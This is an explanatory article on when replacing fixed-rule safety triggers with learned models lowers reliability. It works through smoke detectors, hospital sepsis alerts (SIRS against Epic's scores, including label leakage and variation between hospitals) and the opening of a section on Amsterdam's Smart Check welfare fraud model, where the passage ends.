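# When replacing a fixed-rule trigger with a learned model lowers reliability

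## Fixed-rule triggers, learned triggers and how their reliability is measured

A trigger is the part of a safety system that determines when the system acts. Smoke alarms have triggers, as does any device or office procedure that repeatedly uses measurements to choose between acting and doing nothing. For a long time, most triggers were fixed rules, such as raising the alarm when a measurement passes a limit. Organisations in medicine, public administration, banking, transport and defence have since replaced some of these rules with statistical models, or added a model beside the rule. Comparing the reliability of the old and new triggers is difficult because "reliable" covers several properties, and one can improve while another worsens. The most popular measure of a model's quality also poorly predicts how the model will perform as an alarm.

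A fixed-rule trigger acts when specified measurements pass specified limits, so anyone can work out its output by hand. A learned trigger acts on the output of a model fitted to past data, and no one wrote down the limits that determine when it acts.

### One smoke alarm, built two ways

An ordinary smoke detector is a fixed-rule trigger. It shines infrared light into a small chamber, measures how much of it airborne particles scatter, and sounds an alarm if that one number passes a limit. Korean detectors typically sound when smoke dims a beam of light by 15% per metre, as Ahn, Yang and Lee report in *A multi-wavelength multi-task learning framework for risk-aware fire source classification* (2026). An auditor can read the limit in the specification and use smoke of known density to check whether the detector sounds at that limit. Because the rule has a single limit, this test also shows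 how a working detector will respond at every other density.

Ahn and colleagues built a learned alternative. Their detector has four light sources, from blue to infrared, because a particle's size affects how strongly it scatters each wavelength. The model takes in thirty readings, ten seconds apart, and outputs an estimate of smoke density and one of five answers: normal air, burning paper, burning wood, burning polyurethane foam or cooking hamburger. To fit it, they burned or cooked each material repeatedly in a test room and labeled each stretch of data with the answer the model should give. A fitting procedure then adjusted the model's weights, its internal numbers, to bring its answers close to these labels. The model gave the right answer 97% of the time on two burns of each material that were kept out of the fitting and done in the same kind of test room.

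An auditor can inspect the labels, the list of burns, the test scores and the weights. But nobody can tell from the weights how much shower steam, or what sort of burnt toast, will set off the alarm, and the five answers don't include this either. The only way to find out is to test the alarm with steam and burnt toast.

The line between fixed-rule and learned triggers is not always sharp. Shin, Korchak and Goldenson (2020), in *Machine-Learning Based Smoke Detection*, describe a simple design that multiplies each of a series of recent smoke readings by a learned weight, adds up the products and sounds the alarm when the total passes a cut-off. The calculation can be done on a pocket calculator, but the trigger is still learned because its weights and cut-off come from examples of real and false alarms. The paper suggests placing the cut-off halfway between the closest pair of real and false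 examples, so it depends on only two recordings. It also envisages sending updated models to installed alarms over a network, and after an update an earlier audit may no longer describe the model in use.

### Why people want to replace the rules

The main complaint against fixed rules is false alarms. Water vapour, dust and insects can set off a smoke detector, as He, Si and colleagues note in *BiLSTM-LN-SA* (2025), a paper on fire detection with several sensors. People who have repeated false alarms tend to disable the device, according to *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, an account of tests by NIST, the American standards and measurement institute. False alarms are hard to avoid because "cooking is almost a fire", said Amy Mensch, who led the tests. To reduce them, the current American standard requires an alarm to stay silent while two standardised hamburger patties broil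 ten feet away. NIST found that alarms built to that standard detect fires better than the older generation but are about as likely to go off during ordinary cooking.

Critics also object that fixed rules use few measurements and ignore context. A frying pan and a burning sofa can produce the same density of smoke, and a rule based only on density cannot distinguish them. Such a rule also does not use the signal's history, although smoke from a real fire tends to grow exponentially at first and smoke from cooking tends not to.

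These complaints about simple rules are fair, but a person can also address them by writing a rule that combines two measurements or tests how fast smoke is rising. In *Sensors and Machine Learning Models to Prevent Cooktop Ignition*, Mensch, Hamins and colleagues ran 60 cooking experiments, 39 of which ended in ignition, recorded data from 16 sensors throughout, and analysed the same data with thresholds and with neural networks. Under both methods, the sensor for volatile organic compounds performed best on its own and appeared in all the best combinations. Comparing a one-sensor rule with a four-sensor model therefore changes both the sensors and the method, and the extra sensors may account for much of any improvement.

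### Counting alarms

Four quantities describe how a trigger performs at a given setting. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the trigger catches. Specificity is the share of non-cases in which it stays silent. The base rate is how common the real cases are among everything the trigger examines. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, and the other three determine it. With sensitivity s, specificity q and base rate p:

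PPV = s·p / (s·p + (1 − q)(1 − p))

The numerator is the proportion of all cases that produce a true alarm, and the denominator is that proportion plus the proportion that produce a false alarm.

Suppose a trigger examines 10,000 cases, of which 1% are real, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It catches 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly fires on 5% of the 9,900 others, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real, even though its sensitivity and specificity are both high.

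The same trigger gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Real cases in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

When real cases are rare, improving sensitivity does little for PPV. At the 1% base rate, perfect sensitivity would raise PPV only from 15% to 17%, whereas raising specificity from 95% to 99% would raise it to 48%. Axelsson (1999) made this point about software that detects computer break-ins. Under Axelsson's assumptions, the false alarm rate limits the system's performance and would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before a substantial share of alarms were real. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give a medical example, an 18-year-old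 blood donor whose HIV test came back positive. The test was almost perfectly sensitive and 99.5% specific, but so few people in the donor's group had the virus that the chance of infection was only around 4%.

### Why a better score can make a worse alarm

Most learned triggers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off, or operating point, at which the score raises an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but raises more false alarms, so the choice depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of a false alarm. For a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians often use a cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*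 and insist that the cut-off should be chosen on medical grounds, never because it maximises a statistic.

Researchers often avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarises a model's performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the model scores a random real case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every real case scores above every non-case.

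Romero-Brufau and colleagues think AUROC can mislead hospitals that are choosing a warning score, because it leaves out the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) defends it because its probabilistic meaning doesn't depend on the base rate. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because AUROC is a sound measure of ranking but an alarm needs more than ranking. If every probability from the ovarian tumour model were divided by 100, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but surgeons who relied on the 10% cut-off would never recommend the extensive operation. Van Calster and colleagues give this example and add that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

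Romero-Brufau and colleagues use two sample warning scores for hospital patients to illustrate how a score with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. The score with an AUROC of 0.93 reaches its best PPV, about 11%, at a sensitivity of 85%, where it raises 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. The score with an AUROC of 0.88 has a PPV of 30% at a sensitivity of 70%, and raises six. These alert counts aren't directly comparable, because the first score also catches more patients. But about two in every 100 patients deteriorate each day in this example, so even at 70% sensitivity the first score would raise at least 13 alerts a day, about twice as many as the second.

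Detectors with nearly equal AUROCs can also miss fires at different rates. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two learned detectors of fire and smoke in camera images, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995. With both cut-offs at 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke and the other 8.4%, because a score of 0.5 meant different things in the two models. Sandireddy then set each cut-off separately so that about 5% of a set of images with known fires scored below it. Both detectors now missed just under 5%, so their false alarm rates, 2.3% and 1.4%, could be used to judge which was better.

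To compare two triggers fairly, an evaluator must match them on one measure and compare them on another. The evaluator can set both to raise the same number of alarms and count the real cases each one catches, or set both to the same sensitivity and count the false alarms. Where the old trigger is a rule with a limit already in force, the natural method is to adjust the learned trigger's cut-off until it matches the rule on one measure, then compare the other. Skipping this step may explain some confusion in the medical literature. Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*, observed that reviews of established and newer warning scores had reached conflicting conclusions, and they suspected that differences in how researchers tested the scores were a reason.

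Timing matters as well. Two smoke alarms may catch the same share of fires while one sounds four minutes later than the other. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* points out, for hospital scores, that sensitivity and AUROC as usually calculated do not show how long before an event a score begins to rise. Sandireddy's results hint at the same problem. With the cut-offs set to catch 95% of fire and smoke images overall, both detectors caught only about 91–92% of the images that showed smoke without flames. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so a detector can have a satisfactory average and still do worse on early cases.

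### What "reliable" can mean

Average accuracy, which is what people usually mean by reliability in everyday talk, is a weak standard by itself. In the worked example above, a trigger that never fired would be right in 99% of cases, compared with about 95% for the trigger that caught 90 of the 100 real cases.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability. One of their dimensions is consistency, which means that the system does the same thing when it meets the same conditions again. Another is predictability, which they measure by whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. For triggers, it is more useful to define predictability broadly, as how well people can say in advance what the system will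 do on a given input. Auditability is how well an outsider can establish afterwards why the system acted and whether it followed its specification.

A trigger can have some of these properties without the others. A smoke alarm outside a steamy bathroom may be wrong nearly every time it sounds, yet still be perfectly consistent, predictable and auditable. A learned trigger with frozen weights is normally consistent too, since the same readings give the same score. Replacing a rule therefore puts predictability and auditability at greater risk than consistency. More smoke can only bring a detector with a single limit closer to sounding, but this isn't guaranteed for a model that combines four wavelengths over five minutes unless its designers build it in.

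### Wrong design, wrong execution and changed conditions

A trigger can fail because of a specification error, which is a fault in what it was designed to do, or because of faulty execution, which is a failure to do what it was designed to do. If a smoke detector with a limit of 15% per metre sounds at 15% because someone has burnt the toast, it has followed its specification, and the error is that the specification treats burnt toast as a fire. If dust on the sensor keeps the same detector silent at 30%, the execution is faulty. Repair and better parts fix faulty execution but not a specification error, which every correctly built copy of the device will share.

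With a fixed rule, an investigator can usually tell a wrong specification from a malfunction by comparing the device's behaviour with the written limit. A learned trigger has no written limit. Its specification is spread over the labels, the choice of training data and the operating point, and an error in any of these can make the trigger wrong even when nothing has malfunctioned. Sandireddy found that one of a fire detector's worst misses was a large white plume from a power station's cooling towers, which the dataset labelled as smoke. The detector was arguably right to ignore the plume, but the test counted this as an error, and a model that learned to reproduce the label would raise the alarm over power stations.

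A learned trigger can also become less reliable through distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it receives in use. Sandireddy warns that carefully set cut-offs may stop working when cameras, scenes or weather change, and He and colleagues found that fire detection models designed for one setting generalise poorly to several. A high AUROC gives little protection. According to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, medical models that rank patients well may still behave unstably at the chosen operating point when hospitals use them somewhere new. Fixed rules also suffer when conditions change, as when a smoke alarm is moved from a bedroom to a kitchen, but the owner can still work out what the rule will do there.

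A claim that a trigger is reliable means little on its own. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) require such a claim to come with a definition of failure, the conditions in which the claim holds, and evidence. They consider the evidence valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

Designers who doubt that conditions will stay the same can add a fallback, a simpler mechanism that takes over, or must agree, when the learned part may be wrong. For example, a learned smoke detector could keep the old 15% limit alongside its model. If the limit alone can sound the alarm, the household still gets every false alarm the limit produces. If the limit and the model must agree, the system will miss any fire that either of them misses.

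## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: the SIRS rule and Epic's learned score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's response damages its organs. In the United States it leads to about 1.7 million adult hospital stays and 270,000 deaths a year (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*). Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis resembles many other illnesses and no single test confirms it. Many hospitals therefore program their electronic records to check patients' data continually and alert staff to possible cases. Some alerts use a fixed rule, and hundreds of American hospitals use a learned score from Epic Systems, which supplies their records software. Epic's score may be the most widely used machine learning model in health care, according to *Performance of a Sepsis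 Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

### The rules

The best-known rule looks for the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, or SIRS. It is positive when at least two of four measurements lie outside limits that Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues (2026) list in *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*:

| Measurement | Outside the limits when |
|---|---|
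| Temperature | above 38 °C or below 36 °C |
| Heart rate | above 90 beats a minute |
| Breathing rate | above 20 breaths a minute |
| White blood cell count | above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre |

A patient with a temperature of 38.4 °C and a pulse of 96 meets the SIRS rule. If the temperature falls to 37.9 °C and nothing else changes, the patient no longer meets it, and anyone reading the chart can see why. But surgery and other stresses can also push two measurements past their limits, so a patient recovering from an operation may trigger the alert without having sepsis, even when the rule works as specified.

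Other rules use different signs. The qSOFA rule requires two of three signs: systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or lower, at least 22 breaths a minute, and an altered mental state. NEWS, which British hospitals use widely, adds up points for vital signs, level of consciousness and the need for extra oxygen. In a comparison at 28 American hospitals, NEWS did better than SIRS and qSOFA at every one, so a learned score that beats SIRS may not beat NEWS.

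### How Epic built its first model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It developed and checked the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic has not published the names of the three health care organisations that the data came from, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

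Epic's model is a penalised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for higher risk. A penalty during fitting keeps the weights small, so the model depends less on chance patterns in the training data. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout a patient's stay.

Epic's score is similar in form to NEWS, which also adds up points. But clinicians chose the points in NEWS and anyone can look them up, whereas Epic's weights came from data and belong to the company. Researchers at the University of Michigan objected to this opacity. Epic replied that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, which would help a hospital's own auditors but not outsiders without customer access.

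The inputs included antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic also identified sepsis from billing codes, and called this imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals enter these codes to claim payment, so a model trained to reproduce them learns which patients were billed for sepsis, and some patients with sepsis will not be among them.

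Epic recommends a cut-off between 5 and 8 and leaves the choice to each hospital. An operations committee at Michigan chose 6. A doctor might use physiology to justify a limit on temperature, but physiology gives no reason to prefer a score of 6 over 7. A hospital has to choose by running the model on past patients and counting the missed cases and false alarms at each cut-off.

### The Michigan test

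In 2021 the Michigan researchers published an independent test of the score in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019 and worked out which patients would have triggered alerts at a cut-off of 6. They identified sepsis with criteria from federal health agencies and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The score missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

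Epic's score gave alerts for 18% of patients and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, better than the roughly 18% that the same number of random alerts would have caught. But only 843 of the 6,971 patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, assuming a single alert per patient. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools, includes repeated alerts and gives about 109 alerts per true case for the Michigan study.

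Staff who receive that many false alarms start to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. Watson and colleagues note that clinicians sometimes dismiss sepsis warnings completely. A trigger's measured sensitivity is therefore an upper limit on what it achieves, since a correct alert doesn't help the patient if nobody reads it.

The researchers also estimated what the score would have added to ordinary care. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. Epic cited the same number in its defence, saying that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic also said the cut-off suited a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly but was too low for ordinary physicians and nurses. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more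 than 67% of cases. The choice of cut-off cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on it.

The Michigan researchers did not run a fixed rule on the same patients. They found that Epic's score performed much worse than Epic had reported, but a hospital deciding whether to keep SIRS would have needed a study that compared SIRS with Epic's score.

### Epic's score against SIRS

Researchers at an American health system with five hospitals made that comparison in 2023. They applied Epic's score, SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA, a fuller score of organ damage, to the records of 60,507 admissions between June 2019 and December 2020. About 2.7% of the admissions involved sepsis. At a cut-off of 8, the top of Epic's recommended range, the learned score had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, slightly better than the rules. (Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

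Epic's score was also slower than SIRS. The researchers started the clock 15 minutes before the clinician ordered the antibiotics or blood cultures that counted towards the diagnosis. From then, the median time to a positive result was 7 minutes for SIRS and 68 minutes for Epic's score. SIRS therefore typically turned positive about 8 minutes before the order, and Epic's score about 53 minutes after it.

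Epic told the trade publication Becker's that most of its customers use a cut-off several points lower, which would produce earlier alerts, and that the study had found its score to be the most accurate. Both points are fair, but the score's advantage in accuracy appeared at the higher cut-offs, so a hospital that lowers the cut-off to get earlier alerts may lose that advantage.

The researchers worked from past records, so their comparison cannot show whether patients would have fared better under one trigger than under the other.

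### When the inputs contain the clinician's response

Epic's first model also alerted late in other tests. Across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, meaning that in half of the cases the alert did not come before the sepsis.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The score counts antibiotics as a sign of risk, so it passes the cut-off at 12.20. At one o'clock the last test result arrives and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation would record a correct alert 40 minutes ahead of onset, although the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

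To measure the effect, Kamran and colleagues calculated the model's performance three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. Each time, they used the highest score a patient reached within a progressively shorter period. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is) as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

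| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity at a cut-off of 6 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria, so the bottom row covers the period when a warning would have been most useful. The model ranked patients no better than chance during that period.

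Part of the fall would have happened without leakage, because the record contains fewer measurements early in a stay and any model would do worse with less data. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the same change of period, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Some of the decline is therefore due to the difficulty of early prediction, and the rest probably reflects Epic's use of clinicians' decisions. Before the criteria were met, the simple model did almost as well as Epic's, so Epic's larger set of inputs had added little.

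The labels can also depend on how clinicians responded. Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers now use, requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, and computer versions generally use orders for cultures and antibiotics as the sign of suspicion. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated is therefore labeled as not having it, and the evaluation counts a correct alert for that patient as a false alarm.

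The label's onset time is also doubtful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. An alert three hours before that onset would still have come four hours after the average time at which these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

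The inputs to SIRS are largely free of leakage. Temperature, pulse and breathing rate depend on the patient's condition, not the doctor's opinion of it, and only the white cell count needs a laboratory test. This may partly explain why a crude rule turned positive an hour earlier than a model with far more data.

### Why the same model did better at some hospitals

Independent tests of Epic's first model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of this spread arises because researchers used different definitions of sepsis and, as Kamran and colleagues showed, evaluated the model over different periods. But the model's performance also varied when one team tested it the same way at many hospitals.

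That team studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the hospital with the lowest rate, 4%.

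A higher base rate does not by itself lower an AUROC. The more likely explanation is that patients without sepsis differ between hospitals. In a hospital full of very sick people, many patients without sepsis have fevers, failing kidneys and abnormal blood counts, which makes them hard to tell apart from patients with sepsis. At a small community hospital, most patients without sepsis look well. The researchers concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis would also be easier to recognize.

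Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, reviewed these results along with tests of Epic's other models. Their paper, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), covers 22 independent studies and more than 2.3 million patients. For the sepsis model, the average AUROC across eleven sets of results from three studies was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83 is entirely above that interval.

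| Epic model | AUROC in independent tests | AUROC that Epic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The figures for the deterioration model held up, so the gap varies between Epic's products. The sepsis model's average AUROC of 0.65 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital, because almost all of the variation between the eleven results (99.7%) reflected real differences and not chance. Two of the eleven results come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods. For the study by Kamran and colleagues, the average uses the AUROC of 0.62 instead of the 0.47 from before doctors had acted, so it still includes some credit to the model for cases that staff had already recognised.

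According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the studies in the review mostly concern its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients. The company added that the review's call for local testing agrees with its own guidance. Epic is right about the models' age, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

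### Epic's second version

Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals refit the model to their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had adopted it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1 and 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Version 2 sent the alerts while version 1 kept running in the background, so both scored the same patients. With both set to a sensitivity of 60%, between 13% and 26% of version 2's alarms were real, depending on the site, against 7% to 14% of version 1's. Version 2 was better at every site and cut-off, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92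 against 0.65 to 0.84.

Version 2 also did much better on the problem that Kamran and colleagues had identified. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before a clinician's first relevant order, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. However, staff could see version 2's alerts, which may have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders help to produce the Sepsis-3 label, so some alerts could have been counted as correct because they prompted the orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and note that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

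Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital system around Boston, they fitted version 2 to about 250,000 past encounters and then ran it on 198,494 new ones in 2024. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and between 0.85 and 0.94 for the two official American definitions. For Sepsis-3, it did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate test.

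The overall figure also overstates the model's performance, because 68% of these encounters were emergency visits by people who went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUROC was 0.75. At a cut-off of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but also raised an alarm for 19% of patients without sepsis. Version 2 ranks patients much better than version 1, but only about 11% of its alarms at this cut-off were for patients with sepsis, so staff would still have to check nearly nine flagged patients to find one case.

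Refitting the model at each site makes it harder to reuse one hospital's cut-off at another. To reach 60% sensitivity, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that copied Emory's cut-off could miss most of its cases, whereas the SIRS limit of 38 °C is the same temperature at every hospital.

Epic also advises against relying on version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude up to 30% of sepsis patients at one site. A nurse can still take such a patient's temperature, pulse and breathing rate, which can be enough to meet the SIRS rule. Keeping the rule as a fallback for that first hour would take little extra work. Neither group of researchers tested this, compared version 2 with SIRS on the same patients, or measured whether patients did better.

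### Learned alerts that did better

Several other learned triggers have better results than Epic's first model, but the studies differ in what they compared and whether they followed the patients.

*Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (Bignami, Berdini and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial with the strongest design, a cluster-randomised trial in an emergency department. It randomised groups of patients rather than individuals. Staff caring for some groups received a learned alert in real time, while staff caring for the others used conventional scores such as qSOFA. With the learned alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% in the other groups. The median time from triage to antibiotics was 46 minutes with the learned alert and 50 minutes without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The learned alert had an AUROC of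 0.93, compared with 0.84 for SIRS and 0.73 for qSOFA.

This is good evidence that a learned alert can beat a rule at identifying patients. The gain in care was smaller, and for this alert Bignami and colleagues report treatment times but not deaths. They also describe another learned alert with a specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of only 26%. Two hospitals tried it for eight months, and it led to slightly more lactate tests and fluids but no significant change in deaths, length of stay or transfers to intensive care.

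*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins University, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not.

However, all the patients compared had a TREWS alert, so the comparison measures the benefit of responding promptly. An equally prompt response to a correct SIRS alert might have helped as much. Clinicians also do not respond at random, and if they answered alerts more slowly on overwhelmed wards, for example, prompt responses would look more effective than they were. The study supports the view that a well-run alert can save lives, but it does not show that the alert has to be learned.

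The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which American regulators authorised in 2024, doesn't run in the background; clinicians order it, as they would a blood test, for patients already suspected of serious infection. Watson and colleagues tested it on 6,027 such patients at seven hospitals and compared it with six existing scores and blood markers. Its AUROC for sepsis was 0.82, against 0.72 for SOFA, 0.69 for NEWS, 0.67 for qSOFA and 0.59 for SIRS. Its designers excluded clinicians' interventions and subjective judgements from the inputs, which rules out the leakage that affected Epic's first model.

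More than a third of these patients had sepsis, a far higher share than among the patients a hospital-wide alert covers. The score uses two blood markers of infection that the rules lack, and some of its advantage may come from those tests rather than the method that combines them. The company that makes the score employs several of the researchers, including Watson. They studied stored samples and records, so they could show that the score predicts deaths, but not whether using it prevents any.

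BiAlert comes from a single hospital in Palma de Mallorca, Spain, where a specialist team confirmed each suspected case of sepsis within hours. Borges-Sa and colleagues used these judgements as labels instead of billing codes. On 218,715 episodes from 2014 to 2018, BiAlert had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the best fixed rule, which required both SIRS with infection and qSOFA. The researchers report false positives of 13.1% for BiAlert and 21.7% for the rule. The 13.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the 84% specificity they also report, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

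BiAlert's final system combines a learned model with SIRS, so it did not entirely replace the rule. Its labels are better than Epic's, but leakage remains possible. Nearly three-quarters of its 230 inputs come from the free text of doctors' and nurses' notes. The researchers used only data from before the specialists confirmed a case, but a doctor or nurse may already have written down a suspicion of sepsis by then. They did not test BiAlert at another hospital or study its effect on patients.

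Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University, has passed external validation, which BiAlert has yet to undergo. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at four community hospital sites and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960. Epic's first model varied more, from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The Sepsis Watch study measured how well the model predicts sepsis at other sites, so it doesn't settle whether the model beats a rule or helps patients. Community hospitals are also where Epic's model did best.

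Better inputs and better labels look at least as important as local fitting in explaining the difference between these systems and Epic's first model. The ImmunoScore uses the same locked model everywhere and still had an AUROC of at least 0.71 at all seven hospitals. Its inputs are measurements of the body, which probably vary less between hospitals than ordering and billing habits do. Version 2's improvement seems to support local fitting, but Epic changed the method of fitting, the training data and the way it handles clinicians' decisions at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

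The systems also differ in who has tested them. The results above for BiAlert and the ImmunoScore come from their developers. Epic's first model also looked good when Epic was the only source of figures.

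## Welfare fraud flags: Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen every application for welfare benefits and send the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a learned model that would take over this screening. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to outperform its caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

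The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. People who receive too much must pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city's aim was to protect vulnerable people from such debts, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

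Smart Check replaced caseworkers' judgement, not a fixed rule. Amsterdam had also used a fixed fraud scorecard, since discontinued, but the pilot did not compare the model with it, so the case cannot show that a learned trigger is worse than a rule. It is still relevant because Smart Check, like learned triggers generally, depended on labels, a training sample and a cut-off, and these could have caused the same problems if the model had replaced a rule. The city also disclosed enough for outsiders to trace what went wrong.

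### How the model reached a score

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a model that uses a separate table for each input to convert the applicant's value into positive or negative points, then adds up the points. Training starts with empty tables. It takes one input, builds a very small decision tree that uses only that input to reduce the model's current errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that input's table. It cycles through all the inputs this way many times. Because each tree uses only one input, thousands of trees can be combined into one table per input. Some versions also include tables for pairs of inputs.

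Epic's second sepsis model also combines many small trees, but such trees usually mix several inputs, so nobody can reduce them to a short set of tables.

For an applicant with inputs x₁ to x₁₅, the standard form of the model is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)))

Here b is a baseline, each f is one of the tables, and the outer formula turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a total above about 0.24.

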